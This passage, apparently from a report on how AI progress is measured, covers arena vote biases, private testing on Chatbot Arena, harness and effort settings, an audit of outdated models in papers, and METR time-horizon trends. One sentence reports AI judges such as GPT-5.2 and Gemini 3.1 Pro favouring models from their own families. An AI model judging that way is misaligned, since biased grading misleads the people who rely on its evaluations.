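where the software estimates c from the votes. Suppose that, between equally good models, the one that writes twice as much wins 55% of votes, an advantage worth 35 points. If a new model writes twice as much as its predecessor and leads it by 50 points, the correction leaves a lead of 15.

This correction can remove too much. If the longer answers contain more useful information, some of the 35 points were deserved. The correction also works only for features that software can measure, such as length, headings and lists, and not for qualities such as warmth.

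People do not always prefer longer answers. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied feedback from users of a popular Chinese AI assistant and found that wordiness was the most common fault in the replies users disliked. Disliked replies averaged 836 characters, compared with 748 for well-received ones.

Wordiness also helps explain why people in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tended to rate GPT-3.5's conversation above that of GPT-4o, a later and generally more capable model. Professional writers wrote hundreds of dialogues, such as one in which a chef guides a beginner through a recipe. Models then wrote their own versions of the replies, and five people compared each one with the writer's original, scoring how closely it matched in content and style and whether it reasonably continued the conversation.

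When the researchers examined 60 replies on which the two models' scores differed, they found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging. But the rating instructions capped the content score at 3 out of 5 for any reply wordier than the original, even if it contained all the same information. The raters also never compared the two models directly. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o's replies were less like those of a concise human writer, but not that people generally prefer GPT-3.5.

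Developers can improve this kind of score without making a model more capable in other ways. Subasic and colleagues trained an older Llama model on some of the writers' dialogues. It then scored about 40% higher than the older models for both content and style, roughly level with GPT-5.

Replacing human voters with a language model saves money but can make a decline look like a gain. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared texts for qualities such as authenticity and emotional effect. They chose the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 over its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, only about 43% of the time, while an AI judge chose R1 almost every time. Hong and colleagues also found that some AI judges favour models from their own families. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose those models in 75% to 84% of comparisons.

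### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that large developers could raise their ratings by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

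Picking the highest of several scores introduces a bias, because each score is partly luck and the winner has probably had more luck than the rest. The researchers simulated this with versions whose average rating was 1,200, but their paper reports two incompatible results. In the summary, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 raised it by about 50. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

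In Arena's *Our Response*, the site's operators made a related objection, pointing out that the simulated gain depends on how much the scores vary and that the researchers had chosen this variation arbitrarily. They calculated that the bias would be about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and would vanish as new votes came in. That is plausible if the versions' scores differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high.

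Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, entering the same small Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, but the noise was still large enough to move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Under the formula, that 38-point gap means the higher-scoring version would win only 55% of votes against the other.

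Arena also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. New votes will confirm the rating of a version that people prefer. But Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, objected that Arena had avoided the main issue, which is that letting companies leave failures unpublished rewards them for tuning models to the arena. A company that tests 27 versions is more likely to find a popular one than a company that tests one, but the version visitors like best may not be the best at other work.

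In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That gain equals about 200 rating points under the Bradley–Terry formula, but the training did little for other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. The experiment also doesn't show how much of any company's real rating came from training on arena data.

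Arena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It promised to state this rule explicitly and to label retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would also mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. These measures address lucky scores and secrecy, but developers could still choose the version that best suits the site's visitors.

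Private testing, like other faults in a test, distorts comparisons over time mainly when the amount of it changes. If a company privately tested one version last year and 20 this year, part of its apparent progress comes from the extra attempts.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang and colleagues tested how easily an arena's ranking changes. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena.

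The researchers searched for the most damaging votes, so losing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. The result shows that the top models were nearly tied, but it doesn't show that the whole ranking was arbitrary. The replies in the deciding votes also looked similar in content. MT-bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges and carefully written prompts, was much more stable. A headline about a new leader may therefore describe a difference that no user would notice. The size of the lead and its margin of error are more informative than the rank.

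### The reception of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, it used ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4. In a post quoted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025), Karpathy recalled a hackathon two years earlier where people struggled to find prompts that clearly showed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. He felt the same way about GPT-4.5, writing, "Everything is a little bit better and it's awesome", but not in ways that were easy to point to.

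Karpathy then posted pairs of answers to five prompts and asked the public to vote without knowing which model wrote each answer. GPT-4.5 lost four of the five rounds to an older model, which Willison identifies as GPT-4o and other accounts call GPT-4. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 received 56%, 43% and 35% of the vote in the first three rounds. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5 every time and suggested that testers with "high taste" could see a difference that most voters missed.

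That explanation is hard to test, since anyone who loses a vote can blame the voters' taste. In *On GPT-4.5*, the blogger thezvi reports agreeing with the public on four of the five prompts, mostly because one bad answer was slightly better than the other. Karpathy admitted that informal tests like this one had too few examples and left too much room for confirmation bias.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that the company's own testers had preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of queries in three categories. Karpathy's poll is weak evidence against these figures because it had only five prompts, however many people voted on each. If GPT-4.5 had a 57% chance of winning each round of the poll, it would still win at most one of the five about 11% of the time.

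Those figures equal leads of about 48 to 94 points, which are modest but not unusually so. The original GPT-4, which people now remember as a great advance, beat GPT-3.5 in only about 70% of comparisons, a lead of 147 points, according to a comment quoted by thezvi.

Other tests showed larger gains. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On a coding benchmark from the developer of the programming tool Aider, it scored 45% to GPT-4o's 23.1%, although the much cheaper reasoning model o3-mini scored 60.4%. OpenAI's main models did not match GPT-4.5's pretraining loss until GPT-5.5. Ten times the computation had produced a real improvement, but much of it was in knowledge and prediction, which five light-hearted prompts would hardly test. Every's *GPT-4.5 Won't Blow Your Mind. It Might Befriend It Instead* compares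 judging such a model by chatting with it to testing a new graphics card by doing email.

Disappointment with GPT-4.5 was also partly about price. Fortune (2025) reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, so a buyer could accept that it was better and still reasonably decide it was not worth the extra money.

### GPT-5 and the claim that chat was saturated

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how the company had moved everyone to the new model, including people who preferred GPT-4o or o3. Some users complained that the change had broken their workflows. OpenAI apologised and partly reversed the change.

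The backlash against GPT-5 showed that some users were dissatisfied, but it was poor evidence about the model's ability. People were reacting to the loss of a familiar product as well as to the quality of the new one, and satisfied users had little reason to post. OpenAI had also focused on gains that casual chat was unlikely to reveal. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training.

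GPT-5's gains were clearest on long tasks. In the running-sum tests described earlier, it could carry out five times as many steps in one message as the next-best model, but few people would ask a chatbot to do such long sums.

GPT-5's advantage was smaller in direct comparisons and depended on the judge. In the study of psychological depth, seven people compared 20 pairs of texts by GPT-5, in its automatic mode, and GPT-4o. The group as a whole preferred GPT-5 an estimated 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 points, but individuals' preference for it ranged from 30% to 90%. Many users could therefore find GPT-5 worse even if people prefer it on average.

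That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that models had "already saturated the chat use case". This is a fair description for easy questions. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, raters found more than 80% of the replies from every real model reasonable, including those from GPT-3.5, so that measure could barely show progress.

It is less convincing as a claim about chat in general. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 4,900 queries where an earlier reply had drawn negative feedback, and judged the new answers with a model trained on real users' reactions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a satisfying reply only 57.1% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 34.7% of the time. When a user had already complained, no model repaired the conversation in more than 12.8% of cases. The researchers chose these queries because they were difficult. On ArenaHard and another public set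 of English prompts, the same judge rated more than 80% of replies satisfying on average. Performance was therefore close to saturation on ordinary questions, but models could still improve a great deal in conversations that went wrong, including those in which a task unfolds over several messages.

### What votes catch and answer keys miss

User reactions can reveal differences between answers that no answer key would include. When a user points out a mistake, a model might reply "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate", or it might thank the user for pointing out the error. Both replies admit the mistake, but Hong and colleagues found that users tended to respond better to the plainer one. Users also responded well to replies that anticipated needs they had not stated, and to practical advice rather than excessive caution.

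These qualities affect how useful a product is. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt at recovery. A model that solves harder problems but drives people away at that point is a worse assistant for them.

Newer models tended to satisfy users more, but the trend was weak. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between release date and the share of satisfying replies was 0.52, where 1 means that every model did better than all older ones. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.85.

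Some releases did worse than their predecessors. GPT-5.2 recognised 65.1% of the replies that users had disliked, compared with 50.1% for GPT-5.1, but its own replies satisfied users less often (30.8% compared with 37.1%). With 4,900 queries, that drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it might reflect the preferences of the judge, which Hong and colleagues trained on the users of one Chinese assistant. In a small check, people agreed with the judge's choice between a good and a bad reply 83% of the time.

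## Which model and which settings are tested

Every evaluation score belongs to one version of a model, tested on one date with particular settings. These details can affect a score more than a new generation of model does, but headlines and research summaries often leave them out and report that "AI" can or cannot do something.

### Effort, harness and cost

Users of most leading models can choose how much the model reasons before it answers, a setting called effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's scores on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work:

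| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium (the default) | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 |

At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored just below the median of 44 for comparable models, while at maximum effort it was among the leaders. Maximum effort added 14 points, but each task took six times as long, and Artificial Analysis puts the cost per task at $6.24, up from $1.42. Gaining the last two of those points doubled the time per task.

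GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, the same as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's default and maximum settings. A tester who ran the old model at maximum effort and the new one at a lower setting could miss the improvement. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored only 2 points more than its predecessor, but Artificial Analysis found that it matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A chart of the best scores would not show this reduction in cost.

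The harness can matter even more than effort. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each combination:

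| Effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the standard harness, but in the other harness all six settings scored within about 3 points of one another. Higher scores also tended to cost less here, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

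In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objected to the 99.9% score that OpenAI had advertised. The harness accounts for the last 37 points of that score, but it can't account for most of the progress since the previous model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently from the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on that older model. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so the newer model was far ahead in either harness.

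ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code, and the model built maze solvers and other small programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

### An audit of published evaluations

Academic studies often test models that are well behind the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this gap in *Frontier Lag*, an audit they posted in May 2026 and revised in September. The figures here come from the revision.

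The researchers searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for titles and abstracts that mentioned language models or well-known model names. They found 112,303 candidates, almost all dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They then used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task, such as medicine, law or coding, and reported a numerical result. This left 18,574 papers. Two people checked a sample of the model's classifications.

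To measure distance, Gringras and Salahshoor used the multi-benchmark Epoch Capabilities Index:

gap = index score of the best model available on the test date − index score of the best model in the paper.

Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available. The best available model was improving by about 12.5 points a year, so the median paper was roughly ten months behind on the day of the test. Only 17% of papers tested the best model available.

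The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, which implies that the models in these papers improved about two-thirds as fast as the best ones. Someone who followed AI only through such papers would have underestimated both how capable the best models were and how fast they were improving.

Few papers gave enough detail for a reader to correct for this. Among papers on models with a reasoning setting, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested, and this share rose over time.

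The size of the gap depends heavily on an assumption about dates. When a paper did not give a test date, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, but they are the most direct evidence, and they suggest the gap is much smaller than the headline figure.

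Vague model names are another problem. The audit recorded the best model tested as GPT-3.5 or older in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, but only 207 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others said only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. When the audit instead took these papers' publication dates into account, the overall median fell only slightly, to 9.01.

The search also missed an estimated 40% of relevant papers in two large topic areas, and full text was available for only a quarter of the papers it included. A general index may misjudge how good a model is at medicine or law. Above all, the audit did not rerun any study, so it can't show which conclusions would change with a better model. The audit also did not find that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, so there is no sign that researchers chose weak models to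 make AI look bad.

Cost may be one reason researchers use older or cheaper models, although the audit did not test this. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that evaluating that model once on the Intelligence Index cost $8,708.

### How results age before people read them

Publication delay widens the gap further. Suppose researchers test a six-month-old model in January 2025 and publish the study a year later. In July 2026, a hospital manager reads in the abstract that "language models cannot interpret heart scans". The manager will probably take this as a statement about current products, but the tested model is by then two years old.

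In the audit, the average model in newly published papers was 7.6 index points behind the best available model in April 2023 and 22.5 points behind in April 2026. The later gap equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite a separate study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who examined 11,628 PubMed entries on language models in medicine and found that the time between a model's release and the publication of studies about it was growing.

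Faster peer review would only partly help, because developers now replace some models within days. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) describes a model that arrived a week after its predecessor and scored 4 index points higher. Some studies are also slow for good reason. The Oxford medical trial, for example, had to recruit and test more than a thousand people.

An old result remains true of the model tested, but failures lose relevance faster than successes. A newer model can usually do what an older one could, and it may also succeed where the older one failed. Readers can account for the model's age more easily if the paper names the model in its abstract.

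### Lovely's argument that progress was becoming invisible

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, a TIME essay, that ordinary users were missing much of the progress too. Lovely was responding to a widespread feeling that chatbots had barely improved since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced o3, a reasoning model with large gains on difficult benchmarks, but many mainstream news sites did not mention it, and several were running headlines about a slowdown.

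Lovely's explanation was that the gains were in work most people never do. The best model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions had gone from barely above chance in mid-2023 to better than human experts in September 2024. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, with much of the rise due to better harnesses around the models. But few people fix bugs in large programs, and o3 was not yet on general release. Ordinary users still saw chatbots invent facts and miscount the letters in "strawberry". Lovely feared that politicians and the public would dismiss AI because of such errors and be unprepared for what it could do.

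Lovely had recently held the opposite view. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), Lovely recalled predicting in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint. Lovely credited reasoning models with the change of mind.

The main claim, that progress had not stalled, has held up well. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. People who use chatbots for everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe, would not notice either achievement. Todd's review of forecasts, described earlier, also found that the general public had underestimated progress more than AI experts had.

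Gains still vary widely from one benchmark to another. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor's score from 22.4% to 64.6% on a benchmark of scientific computing, but only from 90.4% to 91.5% on a test of finding information online. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 titled its 2026 review of the model *GPT-6 Astra贵了2.5倍，但我却没看到期待中的提升* ("GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much, but I didn't see the improvement I expected"). The same review noted that the model's score on multi-step office tasks was 2.3 times its predecessor's.

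Results on that office benchmark also show where the argument is out of date. Some of the largest gains are now in ordinary work, such as moving information between documents and spreadsheets. On a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75, and 爱范儿 remarked that earlier models were so slow that people would rather do the work themselves. OpenAI planned to give ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers access within days, but not free users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, but Sol is only 5 points behind on the Intelligence Index. Progress is therefore easier to see than it was in early 2025, at least for people who pay for the models and give them long tasks.

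Some of Lovely's evidence has weakened. MIT disowned a paper that had seemed to show AI speeding up materials science research, and TIME then removed a reference to it. Later audits found faulty tasks and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified, so the rise to 72% may overstate the gain in coding ability. Lovely also relied on headlines and general impressions, not a survey of users, to infer what the public believed.

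### Settings that flatter a model

Unlike researchers with small budgets, developers have an incentive to make their new model look good, so they may test it at settings that few customers use. In its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI reported the highest score across all effort levels for each benchmark. It ran the tests in its research environment or through its service for programmers, and it warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different results. A subscriber who leaves the model at its default effort could therefore get noticeably worse results than the announcement suggests.

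Taking the best of several scores also selects for luck, as with private testing on arenas. The advertised 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the high effort setting, while maximum effort scored 98.6%. That difference is trivial, but on a small or noisy test the best of five or six runs could be several points too high.

Settings that lower the older model's score also exaggerate progress. On a test of exploiting recent software flaws, OpenAI reported 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a sevenfold improvement. According to a footnote, the benchmark's 300-turn limit had lowered Sol's score, and Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that figure.

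High-effort scores are still useful to a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack, because an attacker may use the same settings.

### What makes two results comparable

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models. They consider three items essential: the exact model version, whether the paper's claims concern the best available AI or a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these three would take about two sentences. The other items include the test date, effort level, tools, harness, prompts and number of runs per question.

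The checklist has no separate item for cost, time limits or benchmark version, and all three can change a comparison. At launch, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol as nearly tied on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, at 61.2 and 60.9. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53 points on a revised version, 6 more than Sol. The disappointed Chinese reviewer had cited a ranking from before the revision, in which Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1, but the two models tied on the revised index.

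Full reporting lets readers see that two tests differed, but it does not remove the difference. To measure progress, a tester has to run the old and new models on the same version of the test, with the same scoring and similar limits on time and money. The harness is harder to equalise, because one that suits the new model may handicap the old one. ARC Prize now publishes results from both its standard harness and one that uses each developer's own features. The first lets readers compare models under identical conditions, and the second shows what each model can do with the support its developer designed for it.

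## Scales that compare models across years

No single test suits both the models of 2020 and those of 2026, so researchers who want to track progress over many years either combine many tests into one scale or measure tasks in a unit independent of AI, such as the time they take a person. Both approaches have produced influential charts, but one shows a steady climb and the other an exponential curve.

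### Joining tests through the models they share

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / [ 1 + e^(−a(θ − b)) ],

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One extra unit of ability raises that to 73% if a is 1 and to 88% if a is 2. The log-odds of success are simply a(θ − b), so the formula treats a question as an opponent, much as an arena's ratings treat other models.

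The method can compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link them. In this invented example, both tests have a discrimination of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken (predicted 4%) | 0 |
| B | 90% | 25% | 2.2 |
| C | Not taken (predicted 99%) | 75% | 4.4 |

Model B's log-odds are 2.2 on the easy test and −1.1 on the hard one, so the hard test must be 3.3 units harder. Model C's log-odds on the hard test are 1.1, so its ability is 3.3 + 1.1 = 4.4. Neither test alone could have measured the whole distance from A to C.

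*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The formula doesn't fix a zero or a unit, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

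The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The calculation uses no release dates, so it doesn't force the trend to be linear. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the regularly updated version of this scale and uses different numbering.

A single number can't describe a model that is strong in one area and weak in another. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A model's place on the scale therefore depends somewhat on which tests people ran. The newest benchmarks are also hard to place because most models score near zero on them, and the researchers think their method overestimates how hard these tests are.

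### Measuring difficulty in human working time

METR's time horizon is measured in a more familiar unit, human working time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks that METR used for models released up to May 2026. Most involved software, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. Software engineers, typically about four per task, attempted the tasks with the same instructions and automatic marking as the models. METR combined the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean, so that one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, it lacked enough valid times and used an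 expert's figure instead.

METR then ran each model on the tasks several times and fitted

log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(t),

where t is the human time and α and β are constants for that model. Success reaches 50% when t = 2^(α/β), and that length is the 50% time horizon. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, the curve gives:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
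|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

This model's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR ignores how long the model takes, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for an hour. It also does not mean that the model can do every task a person can do in an hour.

The two scales are closely related. *A Rosetta Stone* found that a model's estimated ability predicted its time horizon fairly well, using the formula

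horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · ability − 4.58).

GPT-4's ability score of 1.60 corresponds to a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 corresponds to about 3 hours. Each additional 0.19 units of ability doubles the horizon, so steady growth of 0.55 units a year doubles it roughly every four months. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line when measured by ability and an exponential curve when measured by time horizon.

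### How much depends on the human times

People differ greatly in how quickly they finish a task, but METR's method treats the average time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, which widened the margins of error on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that many people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

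The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because if the true human times are all twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles, but the time from one doubling to the next stays the same. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon.

An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to faster engineers. If it had, METR's times for long tasks would be shorter than a typical engineer's, and METR would be underestimating the newest models. A true rise from 1 hour to 32 hours over 20 months might appear as a rise from 1 to 16, which would make the doubling time look like five months instead of four.

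Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and allowed its relationship to human time to be nonlinear. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

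The same multiple of time horizon can therefore reflect different amounts of improvement. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and on average it predicted results better than METR's straight line under all twelve scoring methods they tried. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, while the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models. The flat stretch therefore affects the interpretation of progress in 2023 and 2024 more than in 2026. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

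Their method also gives each model an ability score as well as a time horizon. After rescaling, the ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the method's own improved horizons did. METR's figures could therefore be a good measure of ability at software tasks even where the number of minutes is wrong.

Repeating the same tasks more often would do little to sharpen these estimates. When a model attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. The estimates are limited mainly by the number of different tasks, particularly long ones. On long tasks, difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line with the time humans need. The relationship also fails in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's work on questions about videos,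 where the time humans needed was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. This agreement is weaker evidence for the trend than it seems, because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting those models.

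Shorter periods show faster growth. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months:

| Period or report | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
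|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Early to mid-2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The calculation is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, which METR added as models became too capable for the old ones.

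Forecasts show how noisy the individual estimates are. Cotra (2026) predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate had jumped from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too cautious. The November figure was 27 hours, close to the January forecast.

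Epoch AI found acceleration on ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests, but not on WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on each measure and tested how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months. It then added another language model's results to the early ones and repeated the test.

On the three measures where progress sped up, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that don't. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI fitted the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so it is unclear whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

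The three results are also less independent than they look, because all three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace there would have been hard to detect. The evidence for acceleration is strong in programming and mathematics but weak in other subjects.

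METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's gains on ECI were part of the evidence, but outsiders can't check most of the rest. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

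The AI Futures Project reacted within a week by bringing its predictions forward. It had called METR's horizons the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected AI able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The member with the earliest forecast had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. A claim of "twice as fast" can therefore have a large effect on forecasts.

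### The case for an S-curve

Exponential growth often turns out to be the first half of an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's horizons might already have passed the midpoint. They took the 15 models that had set records, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted the curve

horizon = γ / [ 1 + e^(−(δ₁ · date + δ₂)) ],

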